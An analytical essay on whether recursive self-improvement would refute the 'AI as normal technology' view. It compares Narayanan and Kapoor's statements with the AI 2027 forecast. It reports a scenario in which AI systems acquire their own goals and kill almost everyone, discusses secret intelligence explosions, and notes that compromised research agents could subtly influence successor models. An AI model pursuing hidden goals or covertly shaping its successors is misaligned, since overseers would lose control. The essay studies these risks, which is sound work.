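# Recursive self-improvement as the condition under which the normal-technology view of AI would fail

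## The normal-technology view and the idea of AI that improves itself

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence disagree most sharply about speed. Those who hold the normal-technology view expect AI to change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, through gradual use and with people and institutions able to steer the result. Others expect AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers within a few years, after which progress would be faster than any historical precedent. The process they describe is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. If that loop speeds up and produces very large gains in capability in a short time, the result is an intelligence explosion, which some writers call a fast takeoff.

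### The essay and its four stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The title led some readers to expect an argument that AI is unimportant. In their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and that their expectations for AI's effect on work are towards the aggressive end of economists' forecasts.

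"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat AI. The prediction is a median expectation, given without probabilities, and it excludes military AI. The prescription is to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Combining the three makes the view hard to test, because evidence can refute a description or a prediction but can only undermine the grounds for a prescription.

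The prediction depends on a chain of causes between a better AI method and a change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted the chain from the older theory of how innovations spread. It has four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed: methods, applications, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are a method, and a code editor with AI in it is an application. Individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters, and extreme personalisation is a change that adaptation might bring.

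The limits on progress in AI methods include the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. For example, the field sidelined neural networks for decades, though they now underlie nearly all of its successes.

Applications are slower because a product has to work in situations its makers did not foresee. Epic, a medical-records software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool could rely on diagnoses that physicians had already made. That clue was missing for hospital patients who had not yet been diagnosed. A more capable model probably would not have helped,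 since it would have relied on the same clue. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, from criminal risk to child maltreatment, and found that most still used simple statistical models that were decades old. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate how it will fail.

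Early adoption is the stage at which individuals learn to use a product, and headline figures for this stage overstate how much people use AI. One survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report in the *Guide* that almost a year after ChatGPT acquired "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, when adoption was still at an early stage.

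The last stage is adaptation, the changes in organisations, law and custom that a technology needs before it brings much benefit. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they reorganised the factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training. Electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Adaptation can also stall. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

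If this picture is right, speeding up the first stage leaves the other three about as long as before.

### An economic argument and a safety argument

The essay makes two arguments that share little beyond a few premises, chiefly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader could coherently accept one argument and not the other.

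Narayanan and Kapoor argue on economic grounds that better capabilities do not remove the barriers to diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. They add that whatever AI automates becomes cheap and people then move to the work that remains, so they do not expect a large part of the economy to be automated all at once.

Many AI safety researchers concentrate on alignment, the attempt to give an AI system goals that match those of its makers or of people in general. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that doing so is not especially hard. They would rely on familiar engineering methods: audits before deployment, monitoring during it, fail-safes, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and the cybersecurity rule that no program should have more access than its task requires. These methods are meant to limit an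 AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, however capable the system is.

In the second argument, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable if AI systems turn out not to be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance. They believe this will hold, at least for tasks such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interest. The economic argument has no such condition, which is one reason to consider the two separately when asking how self-improvement would affect the normal-technology view.

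### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers first train it to predict the next fragment of a passage. A training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over roughly as much writing as the internet contains. Engineers then train the model to respond to instructions. Finally, they train it on tasks such as programming problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens the patterns that led to success.

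This takes computing power, data and algorithms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetical operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, some 67 times as many. Data used to be mostly text that people had written, and now also includes text that other models produce and tasks with answers a computer can check. Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power and data into ability. A better algorithm gives the same performance with less computing power, or makes possible something that no amount of computing power could have achieved before. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power.

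Researchers find better algorithms by experiment because they cannot derive them on paper. They change one thing, train a small model, compare the result with the old version, and risk a large training run only on changes that improved the result. Someone has to write the code for each experiment and decide which experiments deserve the computing power. Skill at choosing experiments is called research taste.

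"AI improving AI" could mean that an AI system writes experimental code, produces or grades training data, suggests ideas, or chooses among them. Few of the possible meanings involve a model directly rewriting its own weights. Some loops of this kind are years old. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one that begins with a model, M₀, and gives it extra resources, such as longer thinking time or many copies working in parallel with only the best answers kept. With these resources, M₀ performs better than it does alone. Engineers then train a new model, M₁, to reach the same results faster and with less computation, and repeat the process from M₁. AlphaGo, which came to beat the best human Go players, learned this way. The method has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in Go, mathematics and much of programming. It is much less clear whether it extends to work that is harder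 to judge.

The quantity of interest is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it. *AI 2027* uses the term only for algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help, including the time spent waiting for experiments. A large speed-up may not last. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the faster research hits them within about 18 to 37 days.

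### From Good's argument to *AI 2027*

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the design of its successors.

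The argument is valid, but it does not establish how fast the machines would improve. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, the machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly, without an intelligence explosion.

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast the process with dates and numbers, and the main scenario opposed to the normal-technology view. It came out on 3 April 2025, by coincidence less than two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

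The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI systems that can speed up AI research. A Chinese rival steals one of its models, which makes both sides less willing to slow down. OpenBrain's progress goes as follows.

| Date in the scenario | State of OpenBrain's AI systems | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Useful coding assistants that need close management | 1.5 |
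| January 2027 | Almost as good as top experts at carrying out experiments, weaker at choosing them | 3 |
| March 2027 | Better than the best human coders, and much faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers have nothing left to contribute | 10 |
| September 2027 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | about 50 |

By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its AI systems have also acquired goals of their own. In one ending, the company keeps developing AI as fast as it can, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the machines kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes to a safer design and narrowly keeps control.

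In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progress speeds up by much less than the labour behind it increases. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which they equate with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because coding was only one of the bottlenecks. In June algorithmic progress is ten times faster, but it accounts for only half of overall progress. Computing power, which accounts for the rest, grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is about five times the normal pace. Both camps therefore accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how much acceleration is possible despite them.

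The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, and they thought AI progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that his median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The dates have since moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outdoes top experts at practically everything slipped from 2028 to about 2030. Then, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, he moved his median for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving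 at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record partly supports each side. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say its predictions about the effects on society were wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. This is roughly what we would expect if AI methods and their social effects develop at different rates. But it is a single case, from a period when people still did nearly all the research.

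*AI 2027* also differs from the normal-technology view by placing the first effects of AI inside AI companies. A hospital needs years to absorb a new tool, but an AI company that builds a better research assistant can use it on its own code the same day, with no regulator or patient involved. That work then produces an even better assistant.

Self-improving AI seems to pose little threat to a view built on slow adoption. If benefits and harms arrive when people put AI to use, then a company that makes a year of algorithmic progress in a month has sped up only the first of four stages, and hospitals, courts and factories will be as slow as before. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same, and deny that self-improvement is a crux for them, meaning a question whose answer would change their position. Yet they grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, which raises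 the question of why it would matter to their view.

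## What the proponents concede, text by text

Narayanan and Kapoor addressed recursive self-improvement at least six times between April 2025 and November 2026, wording it differently each time. They only once named a condition under which they would say their view had failed, and that condition is the arrival of a certain kind of AI within a decade, rather than self-improvement.

### From the essay to the footnote

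In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff in half a sentence, while explaining how far ahead they look. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They do not claim that progress would stop there, but they see no use in planning for what comes next, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity or computers. This reasoning depends on rejecting fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff would bring that next stage before anyone had adjusted to the world they describe.

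Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI-conducted AI research late in the first part of the essay, almost as an aside, because they have already said that their argument for slow social effects applies however fast AI methods improve. "Perhaps recursive self-improvement in methods is possible," they write, and it would bring unbounded speed-ups in methods. They think it more likely that automation will gradually take a larger part in AI development, which already relies heavily on AI, than that someone will achieve self-improvement at a single moment.

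The proponents allowed from the beginning that the first of their four stages might accelerate without limit. Their essay, which describes a median outcome, rejects fast takeoff as a forecast but does not call it impossible. They also hedged their policy advice. They favour some measures, such as the open release of AI models, that would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They write that policymakers should pursue these measures cautiously and become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

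A month later, some people were saying that OpenAI's new o3 model was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that no capability threshold would bring sudden effects. One reason people treat AGI as a threshold is that it might soon begin to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, partly because of limits outside AI and partly because of bottlenecks in AI research, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong about the research bottlenecks. If they are, self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if widespread diffusion remained slow, so they want early warning systems for self-improvement.

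This goes further than the April essay, which called the speed of progress in methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. The proponents now think a large enough speed-up might make some of those effects increase suddenly, though they do not say which ones. They also separate self-improvement from AGI, and think the world could well have either one while still being far from the other.

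Narayanan was firmer in a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in the late summer of 2025. He said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would not be "an exception to these patterns", meaning the slow adoption of earlier technologies. He added that AI safety requires no extraordinary steps such as pausing AI or banning open-source models. This is the strongest denial among the six statements that self-improvement would change anything, though a spoken remark may not deserve much weight.

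Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* on 9 September 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, had been surprised that their earlier essay barely mentioned self-improvement, and in the guide they admit that they could have been much more explicit. They do not think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external and a better technical design cannot overcome them, and they say this is why they do not discuss it much. In a footnote to that statement, they grant that their whole thesis could be wrong and that this is more likely if someone achieves self-improvement. In the next paragraph they write that self-improvement is "not a crux for us".

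The two statements are a few lines apart, so a change of mind can't explain the difference. Elsewhere in the guide they write that their thesis holds even with self-improvement, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of it. They also expect that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, because the parts of their worldview depend on each other. This fits poorly with the discontinuities they had allowed for in May, since a few sudden effects amid otherwise slow diffusion would make them only slightly wrong.

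### The joint statement and strong AGI

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an account of what the camps had in common. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and the magazine *Asterisk* published it on its blog in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

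Because people use "AGI" in many senses, the six signatories define strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that at least equal top humans at learning, adapting, handling unfamiliar situations, working without supervision and coordinating with each other. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI in the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

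The proponents' economic argument relies on people moving to work that AI has not yet automated. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people could no longer adjust this way.

The admission is clear, but it applies only if strong AGI is both developed and deployed by about the end of 2035. If strong AGI instead arrived gradually and came into use around 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor would not have to concede failure, because they say their framework could remain helpful on a more gradual route. But they also expect, in the same statement, that people will outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which would then be false.

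The concession that the view fails if strong AGI is in use within ten years is also close to being true by definition. In the *Asterisk* statement, Narayanan and Kapoor describe any kind of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. Their earlier example, in *AGI is not a milestone*, is that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If they are right, strong AGI in their sense cannot exist until laws and organisations have changed to accommodate it, which is the last and slowest stage of their causal chain. The concession is then close to saying that the view fails if the slow stages turn out to be fast. That is a fair way to state how a prediction would fail, but it gives no warning, because the upheaval has already happened by the time the condition holds.

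The last of the statement's eleven points covers self-improvement. AI companies are openly planning to automate their own research. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect the result to be an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect something such as a lack of real-world data to hold it back. All six agree that rapid improvements in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret, and that governments should watch for them.

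This is a bigger admission for Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks. Two months earlier, in the guide, they had written that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed, and that people therefore need not worry so much about the speed of development. A secret intelligence explosion would take place during development. They can reconcile the two positions by saying that the danger comes from secrecy, which prevents the oversight that would otherwise limit what a deployed system can do. Secrecy is the reason the signatories give. But governments that look out for a secret intelligence explosion are monitoring the speed of development.

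The *AI 2027* forecasters also concede that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so total progress accelerates, but not dramatically. They add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI that matches top humans in most jobs and AI that matches them in nearly all. With that reservation, both camps hold that partly automated AI research is compatible with the normal-technology view.

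### Crux, evidence and refutation

Recursive self-improvement would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition for failure only if it also led to strong AGI, companies then put the strong AGI to use, and all of this happened within the decade. They have not written that self-improvement alone would refute the normal-technology view, and their footnote from September 2025 and admission from November 2025 do not imply it when combined. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so for them self-improvement is the main route to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will not come out of a laboratory, because building it will require a feedback loop with the real world that limits the pace.

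The footnote itself makes a much weaker claim. If *W* means that the view is wrong and *R* means that someone achieves recursive self-improvement, the claim is

P(*W* | *R*) > P(*W*).

Recursive self-improvement would make the normal-technology view more likely to be wrong, so it would be evidence against the view. It would refute the view only if it made it certain that the view is wrong.

A crux falls between evidence against a view and a refutation of it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word without defining it, but if a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's position, the difference is one of degree. If someone is 80% confident in the normal-technology view and news of self-improvement would lower that to 70%, the news is evidence against the view, but the person would still hold it, so the question is not a crux. If the news would lower their confidence to 30%, the question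 is a crux, but the news would not refute the view, which would still have a 30% chance of being right.

The proponents do not say in the footnote how much more likely they are to be wrong, and they would probably decline to give a number. They argued in the April essay that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate from.

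The footnote is consistent with the statement "not a crux." Narayanan and Kapoor have two separate reasons to expect slow change: bottlenecks in AI research will prevent unlimited acceleration, and limits outside AI would keep its social effects slow even if research did accelerate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of recursive self-improvement, and a 20% chance that the outside limits would then fail. Recursive self-improvement would raise the chance that the view fails in this way from 4% to 20%, but the view would still be 80% likely to be right.

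The result depends heavily on the second number, the chance that the external bottlenecks would fail if self-improvement happened. If that chance is 60%, the chance of the view failing in this way is 12% beforehand and 60% once self-improvement has happened, which is enough to change most people's position. So whether self-improvement is a crux depends on how much one trusts the bottlenecks, and Narayanan and Kapoor trust them a great deal.

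A critic can fairly object to their wording. They say in the main text of the guide that a better technical design *cannot* overcome the external bottlenecks. If they were certain of that, self-improvement would be no evidence against their view and they would not need the footnote. By adding it, they concede that "cannot" means something more like "probably will not". Their advice about breakthroughs needs the same correction, because self-improvement would be a breakthrough and, by their own account, should make readers more sceptical of their view.

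The harder problem for them is that "not a crux" suits their economic argument much better than their safety argument.

The safety argument depends partly on AI not far outstripping people who use AI themselves, and self-improvement directly affects whether that condition holds. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which means slow diffusion does not protect against them. Their confidence about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to build resilience. They could reply that people decide how much power to give an AI system, whatever its capability. That is a serious reply, but it has to hold for systems that improve faster than their overseers can study them. On safety, self-improvement looks much closer to a crux than they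 allow.

### Whether the position has moved

On 10 November 2026, a year after the joint statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that stand in its way. The three writers say that many heads of AI companies see only the potential, that people who want to protect existing institutions see only the bottlenecks, and that few people take both seriously. STABL is for those who do.

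The first item on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), a subject that got one paragraph in the April 2025 essay. "We take RSI seriously precisely because our model of progress differs," they write, meaning that it differs from the model behind most forecasts of self-improvement. They want to test those forecasts and get early warning of AI's effects. They have not changed their minds about self-improvement. People who expect it and people who doubt it should predict different results from such tests, which gives doubters a good reason to run them.

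The central claim is also unchanged. One of STABL's four theses is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor have not disowned the earlier texts either. *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays, includes work from August 2026 and still places both the guide and the May 2025 essay among the foundational ones.

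The proponents now give self-improvement more attention, and perhaps think it less remote. In September 2025 they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close to RSI". By November 2026 they were planning to test regularly, with improved models, whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. That plan has a precedent, though, in their May 2025 call for early warning systems.

The proponents have also begun to treat bottlenecks differently. In the guide, they argued that external bottlenecks would keep self-improvement from leading to superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether such bottlenecks should be loosened. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient. A society that loosened its bottlenecks would benefit from AI sooner, but fewer of the delays that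 the normal-technology view relies on would remain if AI did begin to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the limits worth keeping are those on the power of AI systems, but their view would then depend more heavily on those limits.

None of these texts settles what would count as achieving recursive self-improvement. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor associated it with unbounded speed-ups in AI methods. In the joint statement it results from AI fully automating AI research and development. In November 2026 it is "AI automating AI research itself", and Narayanan and Kapoor had written in May 2025 that AI was already automating a significant portion of that research. The condition in the footnote is therefore already partly met on the loosest of these meanings, but may never be met on the strictest.

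## Which degree of self-improvement would refute which claim

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They do not say how much self-improvement that would take, or which part of their view would fail first. Other writers also use the term loosely. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of it and of related ideas from 28 publications, starting with Good's in 1965. According to a note from the AI evaluation group METR (2026), some people apply the term as soon as AI helps at all to make better AI, others only when AI does the work by itself, and others only when growth becomes faster than exponential. These three developments would have very different consequences for the normal-technology view.

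### Five degrees

The mildest degree of self-improvement is assistance, in which researchers use AI as one of their tools, as they have for years. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

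Under delegation, AI does most research tasks while people set the goals, judge the results and decide what goes into the next model. The leading companies are moving toward this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

Full automation means that AI can do all of a company's AI research without people, but the definition needs a performance standard because AI might do the research badly. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a test early in 2026. Under her test, the leading AI company has fully automated its research if firing its whole technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary, and when she returned to the test that April on the blog Planned Obsolescence,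 she added three milestones. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress on its own, parity when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and supremacy when research would go faster without people, much as a human partner now only hinders a chess computer. She thought at the time that AI agents left to themselves would get stuck and that research would stop within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy.

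Full automation does not determine how fast progress will be, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The two highest degrees therefore concern pace. In a steady loop, AI sustains a constant rate of progress with no additional people or computing power. In an accelerating loop, the rate rises, again with nothing added from outside. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the accelerating loop a self-sustaining acceleration and stresses that it need not follow from full automation.

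Suppose a company has fully automated its research, adds no more computing power, and its AI takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its algorithms. If each doubling takes a quarter longer than the one before, the loop fades, and the third doubling comes after almost four years. If every doubling takes 12 months, the loop is steady and produces four doublings in four years. If each takes a quarter less time than the one before, the loop accelerates. The doublings then take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on, which adds up to 48 months, so in theory the AI would double its efficiency infinitely many times within four years. In practice some limit would stop this much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of infinite growth, a stricter definition than the usual one.

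Nobody could tell these three companies apart during the first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a more general model, in which AI research can start to amplify its own gains before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without this amplification. A company is unlikely to stay in the steady loop, because in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, slightly stronger or weaker feedback makes the loop accelerate or fade. The strength of the feedback can also change, so a loop might accelerate for a while and then fade.

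### Autonomy and speed

The degrees of self-improvement from assistance to full automation differ in how much of the work AI does, while the degrees beyond full automation differ in how fast the work goes. AI's share of the work and the speed of the work don't have to rise together. Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration with the number of human researchers held constant, not at zero, so self-improvement could accelerate while people still direct it. A company could also replace all its researchers with AI and then see progress slow.

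Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes weak from strong recursion by autonomy alone. He works for OpenAI but says he writes only for himself. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried materials for building more railways. It is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. Assistance and delegation are therefore weak recursion, and strong recursion begins at full automation. If human researchers specify the tasks, in pursuit of goals set by human executives, Ball considers the recursion weak however much of the work AI does.

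Ball thinks even weak recursion could improve the best AI systems faster over the next year or so than ever before, and could significantly raise the risks in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. He works at OpenAI, so he has an obvious interest in classifying its research as weak recursion, and he uses the distinction to argue against a ban on improving AI with AI. I see no reason to reject the distinction because of that interest, but it cannot separate a self-improvement loop that fades from one that accelerates.

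In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) classify activities relevant to self-improvement. They find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Ball looks for much the same things when he asks who specifies the tasks. The RAND researchers treat speed separately, and consider it unclear how much AI is accelerating research because the companies do not report on it systematically.

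In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam describes five types of self-improvement, taking both autonomy and speed into account. They range from higher productivity for human researchers, through growing autonomy with diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. So someone can expect strong recursion and still reject an intelligence explosion.

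### Three claims

Self-improvement could threaten three claims of the normal-technology view: that AI's impact is slow because diffusion is slow, that people keep control because they decide what power AI gets, and that the medium term is foreseeable enough to plan for. In the table, a claim survives if the reason for it remains intact, is strained if that reason is no longer enough by itself, and fails if the reason no longer holds.

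| Degree of self-improvement | Slow diffusion | Human control | Foreseeable medium term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Delegation | Survives | Survives, with some strain inside AI companies | Survives |
| Full automation, then a fading loop | Survives | Strained | Strained while the burst lasts |
| Steady loop | Survives | Strained | Strained, more so at a faster pace |
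| Accelerating loop | Strained | Strained, and fails if people cannot check what they approve | Fails |

The diffusion claim is the hardest to refute, because it concerns what happens after a model exists. An accelerating loop would undermine it only if AI became good enough to shorten those later stages too, for example by running a company without waiting for its staff to adapt.

Greater autonomy mainly threatens the claim about control. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that no program should have more access than its task requires restricts very little when the task is the whole of AI research. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents inside AI companies already have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. People still judge the results under delegation, but under full automation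 they may keep the right to refuse AI more power while depending on AI for the tests and reports that would give them grounds to refuse. An accelerating loop also leaves them less time for each decision. Some limits would still work, since people can cut off a system's electricity without understanding it, but they have to know when to do so.

Rapid self-improvement threatens the claim about the medium term. If each round of self-improvement yielded smaller gains than the last, the world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would arrive sooner than they expect, but their description would still hold. If self-improvement accelerated instead, AI would soon move beyond that world, which is why the April 2025 essay had to set fast takeoff aside.

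### Faster research and ordinary customers

Suppose a company's research doubles in speed but its customers adopt its products no faster. Whether this leaves the diffusion claim intact depends on why diffusion is slow.

Diffusion might be slow because of a fixed delay, or because organisations can absorb only so much change in a year. If customers always take four years to make good use of a new model, then four years after the speed-up their tools begin to improve at twice the old rate, and society changes twice as fast. If the limit is how much change organisations can absorb, better models accumulate faster than they can be used, and the speed-up makes little difference. The normal-technology view needs the second explanation, and its proponents seem to have it in mind. In their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan write of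 "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic impact.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A firm that already answers its customers with a chatbot can replace the underlying model overnight, while a hospital that has to retrain its staff needs longer. The economic argument is therefore weaker for improvements to AI that people already use than for the first introduction of AI.

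Slow adoption by customers may also hold back an AI company. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that distinguishes better models from their wider effects, points out that AI companies need real-world use to justify the cost of training, to collect data, and to learn their current models' strengths and weaknesses. A company whose research runs far ahead of its sales eventually has to persuade investors to pay for the difference. All three claims would still hold if AI progress became twice as fast. Someone who had planned for a certain model in ten years would get it in five, which would be inconvenient but would not lead to a different kind of future.

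### Full automation in secret

A company could plausibly automate all of its research and tell nobody. In an earlier essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball expected AI research to be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". He also thought that most people might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, just as a bystander may see little difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300.

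If a company keeps its self-improving AI secret, the diffusion claim still holds, because customers cannot adopt a model they have never heard of. People still decide what power the AI gets, but they are a few executives and engineers at one company. Outside auditors, regulators and customers, whom the normal-technology view relies on for much of AI's safety, have no part in the decision. Full automation also makes the secret easier to keep, because fewer researchers could object or talk to a journalist.

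For everyone else, the claim about the medium term fails whether the self-improvement loop accelerates or fades. Legislators would be planning around the models they could see, which might be far less capable than the best ones that existed.

An AI system that conducts all of a company's research is already deployed, even if the company never sells it, and it has access to the code and data from which the company will build the system's successors. It could therefore do harm even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could argue, a model does no harm until someone deploys it. This is a good reason for governments to watch for secret and rapid improvement, as the two camps agreed in their joint statement.

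### A superhuman researcher that needs years of trials

In the case most favourable to the normal-technology view, AI far exceeds human researchers at improving AI but needs years of real-world trials before it is useful for much else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for something like this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI to optimise AI research, from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. The narrow capabilities alone could drive an accelerating loop, which would be self-improvement in the strictest sense but would have little effect on hospitals and factories.

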